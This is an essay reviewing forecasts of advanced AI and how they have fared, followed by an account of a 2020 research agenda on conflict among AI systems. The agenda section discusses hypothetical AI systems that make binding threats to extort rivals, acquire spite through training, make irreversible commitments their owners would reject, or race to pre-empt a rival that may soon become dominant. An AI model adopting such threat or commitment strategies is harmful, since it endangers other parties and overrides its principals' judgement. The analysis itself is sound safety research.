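It also conflicted with their own model, since in August even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions, such as how much AI improves as computing power grows and how quickly it learns to choose promising experiments. The authors kept only the futures that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

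They then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The dates moved later because, although going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, most of the simulated futures that reached 1.7 had been accelerating even faster.

Filtering a model this way is reasonable if its structure is sound and only its assumptions were off. It is riskier when fewer than 4% of the simulated futures fit, because those that do are the model's extremes and may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for an explanation of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

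Besides using the model, they extrapolated three trends. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. The third trend was in the share of Anthropic's research that AI could lead. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) used ratings from its own models to estimate that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Continuing that trend gave late 2027.

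All of these dates fall within about a year and a half, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because most of the methods use Anthropic's data from the same few months. Several also depend on estimates by Anthropic's staff or models of how useful AI is. If Anthropic overstates AI's contribution, most of the dates are too early. The agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on the choice of curve.

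The last step, from replacing AI researchers to beating top experts at virtually everything, is supported by even less data. The 35–65% chance before 2028 depends on this step, and so on the assumption that automated researchers would improve AI in all areas within months.

### Why the two forecasts differ

The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best people at virtually all tasks, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them. A system that met the project's definition would therefore have nearly all the abilities that LEAP requires. LEAP also sets conditions on cost, commercial release and panel agreement, and a company might well not release its best system for a time. These conditions could delay AGI by LEAP's definition by a few years, but hardly by twenty.

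The project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while LEAP's panelists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that could affect progress. This assumption matters more for Lifland and colleagues than for most forecasters, because they want governments and companies to stop AI development. Even so, someone who gives a 50% chance without a slowdown, and a 30% chance that a slowdown happens, would give at least 35% overall. That is well above the 20% that LEAP's median expert implies for 2039, twelve years later.

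Who answered clearly matters, but LEAP's share of economists does not explain the gap between the two forecasts. In the panel's first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It found statistically significant differences in only 32 (7.8%), not far above the 5% expected by chance. Forecasting experience also explains little, since the superforecasters' median year was only three years earlier than the experts'. The AI Futures Project is different because its authors forecast advanced AI for a living, and people who expected nothing dramatic would be unlikely to take up that work. This may give them better information, stronger prior convictions or both.

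*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares the views of Anthropic staff and US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, versus 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so better information about today's systems would not necessarily bring their forecasts together.

The six months between the forecasts account for some of the gap. LEAP's panelists answered before METR's report, and some would presumably give earlier dates now. But they don't change their minds quickly. The institute has twice asked them to rate the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The AI Futures Project's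 forecast was also far from the panel's before the report appeared. In April 2026, as LEAP's survey was starting, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in mid-2028.

The remaining question is what happens once AI can do AI research. The project expects a loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, until one company's systems outperform people in every field. If the loop is strong, automated researchers will soon close the gap between today's AI and the work of a lawyer or a hospital manager, so the current size of that gap hardly matters. If it is weak, automating each occupation requires its own data, experiments and testing, and AGI as LEAP defines it arrives only when the last occupation has been automated. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach the top of the scale, the level of the rise of humans. People who believed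 in a strong loop would probably have given a much higher figure.

The panelists' reasons differ more than their numerical forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier wave, some argued that soaring company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise revenue dramatically without hiring. A median date in the middle of the century may therefore represent the views of few panelists.

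METR's evidence is a good reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, because it suggests that the loop has started in at least one company, but it is a much weaker reason to accept the project's full range. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the project is right, the Superhuman AI Researcher should exist by the end of 2027, and a steady or falling rate of improvement at Anthropic before then would be strong evidence against its forecast. LEAP's forecast is harder to test, since AGI in 2030 and no AGI in 2060 would both fit it.

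## How near-term forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because their dates are still in the future. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. Every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and more than a third of the 95 had put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

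This record is biased because only forecasts of early dates have had time to be proven wrong. A 1970 forecast that human-level AI would take a century has not yet been tested. Forecasts for the next few years are a fairer test because they can turn out too high or too low.

### The public forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited the public to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI and the organisers analysed the results. Most of the 421 forecasters heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so as a group they expected it much sooner than the researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

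Five questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, so some of the starting scores changed.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
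| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with errors in both directions. They look less accurate if one compares expected and actual gains instead of final scores. On Cybench, the median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. On OSWorld, the expected gain was about 36 points, and the actual gain was about 48.

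The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath came from two errors that cancelled out. The median forecast made before o3's announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The starting score of 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, while the result came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower scores. The best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%.

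The largest error was on revenue, partly because the starting value was outdated. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters said they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8.

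The forecasters expected the public to become much more worried about technology, but public concern barely rose. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply picked a small round number.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Forecasters had to predict how the company would grade its models as well as what the models could do.

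Benchmarks may be easier to forecast than revenue or public opinion because past scores are public and percentage scores cannot exceed 100. Some forecasters gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. But each question had only one result, so the low figure for revenue reflects one result that surprised many forecasters, and is weak evidence that they are overconfident in general.

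### Does one good year support a date of 2030?

The survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but its results give good reason not to conclude from this that HLMI is on track for their median date of 2030, as the AI Futures Project said one might "naively" do. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If people with early and late dates predict benchmarks equally well, we cannot use their accuracy on benchmarks to decide which dates to believe.

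People who expected HLMI earlier tended to forecast higher scores. But a forecast date also depends on how much work someone thinks will remain once scores are high, which the survey did not test. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about what benchmarks measure, so both could have forecast every score in the table correctly.

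A year is also too short to reveal a moderate error about the pace of progress. Suppose HLMI is 30 years away at the current pace, and a forecaster thinks progress is 25% faster than it is. Her date for HLMI will be six years too early, but after one year she will have overestimated progress by only three months' worth, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

Some people who expect advanced AI soon did very well. Cotra came third out of 413 on the leaderboard, and three members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st. The project named only staff who had agreed to share their results, so these ranks are not a fair sample of its forecasting. They do show that people who expect advanced AI soon can make careful short-term forecasts.

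The 2030 date is ambiguous because sources describe the survey's definition of HLMI differently. Epoch AI reports that it apparently included physical work, but the AI Futures Project describes it as covering only cognitive tasks. Respondents who considered only cognitive tasks were forecasting an easier milestone.

### Panels that expected slower progress

More experienced forecasters have done worse on benchmarks. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in particular risks took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

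On AI, both groups expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models did much better than they had anticipated on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These are the chances the two groups had given to the results that models achieved:

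| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Events given a 25% chance should happen about one time in four, so no single result here discredits the experts. The superforecasters' estimates are harder to defend. But the same few models did well on all three tests, so the results are not independent, and together they are only somewhat stronger evidence against the forecasters than a single result would be.

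The superforecasters also doubted that very powerful AI was near. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060 and a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Because they underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks, they have reason to move these dates earlier, but they can't work out by how many years from the size of their error on a test of school and university subjects.

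The experts on LEAP's panel have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test was small, and that this score meant five correct answers out of 15. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still far too low, but on a test this small each correct answer adds almost seven points.

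In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panelists to forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measures a task's length by the time human experts take to do it. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

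About 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by December had happened before the survey closed. The forecast is for the longest time that any model reaches, so the figure cannot fall, and companies have released stronger models since May. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is therefore very likely too low.

Their next forecast looks doubtful too. The median expert gave even odds of AI completing eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR originally estimated that task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from 3.1 to 8 hours in less than ten months, or by early 2027.

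### Milestones that came early and late

AI researchers have been forecasting specific achievements since 2016, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 narrow tasks about six and a half years after the survey. The researchers' median answers implied that about nine would have been achieved by then, and he judged that ten were. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

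Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which a later version of his post corrects to 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The researchers did better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down probably hurt the researchers' score. Still, the result suggests that they were better at judging the overall pace than at picking which tasks would come first.

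Levermore views the forecasts more favourably, because their score got worse when he moved all the dates substantially earlier or later, or shuffled them between tasks. A reader of the post objected that ChatGPT could do several tasks within months of the 2022 survey, which had put them about five years away, and that this made the earlier success look like luck. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 survey and found that researchers had since moved 15 of them later.

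The table lists eight achievements from the 2023 survey and the date by which researchers thought each had an even chance of happening. For tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, it includes the 2016 forecasts listed in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Achievement | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | – | By 2028 | Met |
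| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence request | – | By 2028 | Met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | By 2033 | Not met by 2021, so the first date was too early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | By 2033 | Met in 2025 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | – | 2040 | Not met |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | – | 2042 | Probably met |
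| Routinely produce theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2045 | Largely met |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | – | 2050 | Met in 2026 |

The researchers' worst errors were in mathematics. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, well above the best student. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), people had mostly given the model a single prompt per problem. The item about theorems is largely but not fully met, because it also requires AI to choose what to prove.

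The last item requires AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems "without more input from humans". There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 mathematicians and AI together produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The human help would disqualify that proof under the survey's wording, but less famous open problems also count, and OpenAI's model had solved some of those with almost no human input. This took three years, compared with the 27 that Grace and colleagues had estimated.

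The dates forecast in 2023 that appear in the table are all still in the future, so outcomes so far can only show that a forecast date was too late. We can't tell that a date was too early until it passes, as happened with the 2016 forecast for laundry. The milestones reached early are also related, since the same general improvement in reasoning helps with competitions, theorems and open problems.

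LEAP had asked a looser question that counted substantial assistance from AI on the Millennium Prize Problems as well as a complete solution. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is modest evidence in favour of the more confident group. An expert who said 81% gave it 2.7 times as much probability as one who said 30%, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now put about 73% of her trust in the first. The proof's early date is more surprising than the proof itself, because the median expert had given it a 10% chance of happening by 2027.

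Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a stricter condition. AI has to settle a problem independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. An AI-assisted proof does not count. The question's 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

### From benchmarks to HLMI

Benchmark results can test the reasons behind a forecast of HLMI. Someone who expected HLMI late because they thought scores would rise slowly was wrong about the scores and should now give an earlier date. But these results are no reason to change the forecast of someone who expected HLMI late because they thought high scores would come without translating into useful work.

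Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that AI research, unlike RE-Bench, can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Forecasters could correctly predict progress on a series of such tests without AI reaching HLMI.

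Revenue may be a better guide to usefulness, because customers pay only for what they expect to help them. Its growth in 2025 suggests that AI was becoming more useful as well as improving on tests. But revenue of $30.4 billion a year is well under a thousandth of what workers worldwide are paid, so it is weak evidence of how AI will do at jobs where it is not yet used.

The timing of HLMI depends on the slowest area of progress, so reaching a mathematics milestone two decades early does not bring HLMI closer unless the same systems can also speed up progress on tasks such as house wiring. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on this feedback loop, which no benchmark in these surveys measured directly.

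Better evidence would come from questions that people with early and late dates answer clearly differently, such as how much paid work AI will do without supervision in two years. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. If their dates for AGI include both early and late ones, as the 2025 forecasters' dates for HLMI did, their accuracy will not show which dates are more likely to be right. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

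## The 2020 research agenda on cooperation among AI systems

If we cannot yet tell from past accuracy which forecasts to trust, people who want to prevent conflict among AI systems have to plan without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that tries to reduce the risk of advanced AI causing suffering on an astronomical scale, published a research agenda on preventing such conflict. Clifton, who wrote it, discussed forecasts only briefly, citing the 2016 survey of AI researchers for "considerable uncertainty" about the timing. He argued that the possible consequences were serious enough to start work at once.

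### The argument for starting early

Clifton did not set out his case as a numbered argument, but its steps are roughly these:

1. When very capable AI systems fail to cooperate, the losses could be far larger than those from human conflicts.
2. Machines may differ from people in how well they can make credible promises, rewrite themselves or build successors, and predict each other's behaviour. Existing knowledge of human conflict may therefore not be enough.
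3. Some questions about cooperation matter for many possible kinds of AI, so researchers can study them before anyone knows which kind will arrive.
4. Engineers may have to make some design choices early, such as how much of a system's workings other systems can inspect. Those choices could determine which peaceful settlements are possible later.
5. Research on these questions should therefore start now, although nobody knows how much time is left.

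The premises about large losses and about what machines can do don't depend on when AI systems arrive. The premise about general questions depends on timing slightly, because a longer wait gives AI more time to develop in ways that nobody has considered. Timing matters most for the premise about early design choices. The deadline is the day engineers settle the design, which could be years before transformative AI exists. Waiting five years would probably do little harm if that day is thirty years away, but almost no new theory will be ready if it is next year.

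The conclusion also depends on research begun now producing something useful in time and on developers using it. Clifton left this open, and high stakes don't guarantee it. Clifton proposed studying how game theory influenced Cold War policy and how cryptography influenced computer security, to learn when formal research affects important decisions.

### Why opponents fight when both lose by it

Much of the agenda builds on the puzzle of why countries fight wars when a peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. Country A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting. On average, A would get 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and B would get 40 − 20 = 20. Both would therefore do better with any division of the territory that gives A more than 40 and B more than 20.

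The political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations in 1995:

- **Indivisible stakes:** the two sides cannot divide the prize, and neither can compensate the other for giving it up.
- **Private information:** each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead the other about them.
- **The commitment problem:** the two sides cannot bind themselves to a settlement.

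Indivisible stakes look the easiest to deal with. Suppose the territory is a holy site that neither country will share. Clifton borrows a solution from another political scientist, Robert Powell. If both countries trust a war simulator in which A wins 60% of the runs, they can let a single run decide who gets the site.

| | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|
| War | 40 | 20 |
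| Simulated draw | 60 | 40 |

More generally, suppose the prize is worth *d*, A's chance of winning a war is *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting. War gives A *pd* − *c* and B (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*, while the draw gives them *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*. Each side therefore gets *c* more from the draw, whatever the odds.

Clifton concluded that private information and the commitment problem are the more plausible causes of war between rational opponents. But the draw turns the difficulty of an indivisible prize into a commitment problem. The loser gets nothing by accepting the result but could expect 40 from a war if it is A, or 20 if it is B, so it attacks. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series, that a lottery over a holy site works only if the countries have bound themselves to honour the outcome. In this example, it would be enough if attacking after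 a lost draw carried an inescapable penalty of more than 40 for A and more than 20 for B.

A commitment problem can also arise when power is about to shift. Suppose B is arming so fast that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% this year to 20% next year. A war next year would be worth nothing to A on average (20 − 20), so B could then demand almost the whole territory. A would settle now if B could bind itself not to use its new strength. If B can't, A does better to attack this year, for an average of 40 (60 − 20). AI systems whose abilities grow quickly and unevenly could often give their rivals this motive to attack early. Clifton cites some experimental support for the general idea from a study by Kai Quek, in which people playing a war game fought much more often when nobody could enforce commitments.

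Private information can cause a war even if both sides reason perfectly. Suppose that countries A and B must divide something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each side loses 20 from the fighting. Each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the country itself knows which. A strong country always beats a weak one, and if both are strong, A wins 60% of the time. If both are in fact strong, A doesn't know this about B, so it puts its chance of winning at 80%, halfway between 100% and 60%. B puts its own chance at 70%, halfway between 100% and 40%. After subtracting the loss of 20, A expects 60 from a war and B expects 50. These add up to 110, so no division of the 100 can give both countries as much as they expect from fighting.

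If both learned the truth, they could settle on 60 and 40. A could announce that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same to get a better deal, so B has no reason to believe it. Clifton describes a result by Fey and Ramsay. Under their assumptions, which include that both sides know the costs of war, a peaceful settlement exists only if those costs are high enough, because the settlement has to give each side at least what its strongest possible version would expect from fighting. In this example, war would have to cost each side at least 25. If it cost each side 30, strong countries would expect 50 and 40 from fighting, which leaves 10 to spare.

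### What AI systems would need to settle peacefully

For AI systems to replace a real conflict with a simulated one, all of the following would have to be true:

- Both sides trust the simulator and the data that goes into it, including data about strengths that each side has reason to exaggerate.
- Each side can reveal its strength without giving the other a way to defeat it.
- The loser cannot back out.
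- Each side cares about the cost of fighting.

The last condition could fail if training makes a system spiteful, so that it treats harm to its opponent as a gain. Suppose A valued each unit of B's losses at half a unit of its own gains. Each side loses 20 in a war, so B's loss would be worth 10 to A, and A's net loss from fighting would fall from 20 to 10. Clifton thinks an AI system would probably still lose something in a conflict, but a smaller loss leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war.

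Machines might meet the other conditions better than people can. For example, two AI systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need for a deal. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton developed a mathematical framework for such arrangements, in which a system discloses its private information only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. Clifton reports that systems that can do this always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning that no other outcome would be better for everyone. The systems would still have to find that equilibrium and verify that the copies are genuine.

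Commitment could also become easier. The agenda describes Moshe Tennenholtz's construction for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too.

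This construction is fragile because two programs that would behave identically can differ by a single character, and then both defect. Reading a program also doesn't prove that it controls what happens. In Clifton's example, two robots must press a button to make their moves, and one could show the other a cooperative program and then press the wrong button. Most advanced AI systems today are neural networks, and reading their code reveals little about how they will act. The two systems could instead build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, but each would still need to check what they had built.

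Even if very advanced systems could do all this, earlier ones might not. Clifton suggests that AI may become able to start destructive conflicts well before it can inspect an opponent or design a trustworthy successor. Even a system that could make itself more transparent might put this off, because a rival could get ahead while it did the work. This makes the premise about early design choices more convincing, since the danger comes from the order in which abilities arrive, whether they arrive in 2030 or 2090.

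### Commitment races

Being able to make firm commitments can itself cause a disaster. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The agenda gives these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws out the steering wheel where B can see it, B's best response is to swerve and lose 1 instead of 10, and A gains 1. B could have done the same, so each has a reason to commit before the other, a situation called a commitment race. Clifton took the idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined the Center and now leads the AI Futures Project.

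The danger is that both drivers commit before either sees what the other has done. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *x* that B has already thrown out the wheel, and that B will otherwise swerve. A's average payoff is (1 − *x*) − 10*x* from committing and −*x* from swerving, so committing is better whenever *x* is below 10%. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed, both throw out their wheels and crash, though neither has made a logical error.

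In a game of chicken between AI systems, driving on could mean making a binding commitment to carry out a threat unless the other side meets a demand. A system that commits early puts pressure on its rivals but knows less about what they have committed to. Transparency can help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it, so being observed makes such commitments more attractive.

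The agenda suggests a more careful kind of commitment, in which a system carries out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular division of the prize. If both systems propose equal shares, neither carries out its threat. But if one proposes equal shares and the other proposes shares based on contribution, both commitments can fail at once. In 2022 Clifton suggested that when two commitments clash, both systems move to a second bargaining procedure, then a third if necessary. This reduces the risk but can't remove it, because at some point each system has to commit without knowing everything the other has committed to.

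### Could the research make threats worse?

Clifton raised this possibility himself. In one of his examples, a threatener demands resources from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If nobody makes a threat, both get 0.

If the threatener cannot commit to its threat, a rational threatener backs down once the target refuses, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying the threat out. The target can predict this and refuses, so there is no reason to make the threat. If the threatener can commit, the target must choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in, and the ability to make believable promises has made extortion profitable. If the target refuses anyway, perhaps because it has made a commitment of its own, the two sides lose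 12 between them.

People do not always behave like the rational players in this example. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so. AI systems that learn from people, or that train against one another, might acquire similar habits, so threats could be believable even without better commitment technology.

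One possible defence is a surrogate goal. The target's AI system would adopt an extra goal that does not matter to its owner, and would respond to threats against it exactly as it responds to threats against what the owner values. A rational threatener will target the surrogate if attacking it means a slightly smaller loss. In the agenda's example, a threatener who carries out a threat against the surrogate loses 1.9 instead of 2, and the owner loses nothing instead of 10. The threatener must believe that the surrogate goal is real, and the system must give in about as often as before, or the threatener will go back to threatening what the owner values. A surrogate goal makes failed threats less destructive but doesn't stop extortion, because the owner still loses 5 whenever the system gives in.

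Clifton responded to the broader worry by making the dangers of the research part of the agenda. He noted that some critics blame idealised models of rationality for harm done in Cold War strategy. In 2022 he added that small improvements in commitment could increase the total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate some of its causes. This is a good reason to study commitment tools before spreading them, but it doesn't fully answer the worry, because people who want to make threats can also read published research.

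### Research that comes too early

Clifton also addressed the objection that nobody can prepare for AI systems whose design is unknown. He accepted that his formal tools might be of limited use for the systems that developers actually build, especially those whose reasoning is hard to interpret. But he argued that some features of current AI would plausibly persist, and that experiments with current systems could help researchers prepare even if those features did not.

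The Center's later work gives some support to both sides. According to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, its researchers were building a repository of tools for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Two years later they were developing tests for large language models, and evaluating such models was one of the conflict group's three priorities for 2023. Experiments tied to one type of AI had quickly lost priority. The theory of bargaining lasted longer. The Center's *Research* page still describes the 2020 agenda as an influence on its priorities in 2026, but the Center's continued use of the theory doesn't prove that developers will use it.

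Future AI may also be able to do much of this research faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* describe using human-level AI research assistants as one plausible way to make substantial progress on its agendas. This is a reason to leave some theoretical questions for later, but people must answer others before such assistants exist, including how far to trust the assistants' advice about bargaining.

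Work on alignment, which aims to make AI do what its users want, might also prevent conflict without any separate research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series by Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, argues that technical research on conflict makes a difference only if two conditions hold. First, AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid conflict on their own, either because they lack the ability or because conflict doesn't set back their goals. Second, general alignment work must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing the risk.

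They think both conditions could hold. Alignment would be insufficient if a faithful system made an irreversible commitment that its owner would have rejected after more thought. It would be unnecessary if developers could prevent spite in a system that has other bad goals, for instance by not rewarding it for harming competitors early in training. The series mainly describes these possibilities and doesn't estimate their probability. They expect the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large such conflicts are, and whether work on them is more effective than work on alignment.

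### One dominant system

If a single AI system, or the group that controls it, becomes far more powerful than all the others, it will have little need to bargain with them, so research on bargaining would matter much less. Clifton agreed that, all else equal, one dominant actor would lower the risk of conflict, at least once it was dominant.

The period before that could be the most dangerous. A developer that expects a rival to become unbeatable next year has a reason to act before its own power disappears, as country A does when B is arming. Clifton also pointed out that scholars of international relations disagree about which distribution of power is safest, and that trying to produce a single winner could encourage an arms race. He called for more detailed research on how likely each distribution is and how safe it would be.

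Whether a single AI system becomes dominant depends partly on how fast AI improves. Clifton suggested that sudden jumps in ability might make a single winner more likely than gradual progress would. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will accelerate until one company's systems outperform people in every field. That forecast therefore gives less reason to study long-term bargaining than a forecast of slow progress at many companies. But a developer could lead without being dominant, since rivals a few months behind may still be able to do a lot of damage. Even a 70% chance of a single dominant system leaves a 30% chance that several powerful systems will have to deal with one another.

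### How the Center's priorities have changed

In its plans for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk made cooperation and conflict its first priority. Its second priority covered AI that might want to cause suffering and the influence of malevolent people. During 2021 its staff helped set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperative AI. The Center's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports that another non-profit, acting partly on the Center's advice, committed $15 million to the foundation.

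The same review lists "more considered views on AI timelines" among the year's research progress but doesn't explain how those views affected the Center's priorities. It also says that the Center's best ideas for reducing the worst risks were still either indirect, such as doing more research, or too uncertain to put into practice.

In 2022 the conflict group began to move from modelling the causes of conflict to evaluating specific remedies and testing language models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), the group started with methods for evaluating how language models behave and reason about cooperation, because further research depended on these methods. A funding shortfall led the Center to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%. Timelines featured in the Center's other work that year. Two researchers modelled when to spend money on AI safety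 and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. One of them planned to help calculate the value of different kinds of safety work under different timelines.

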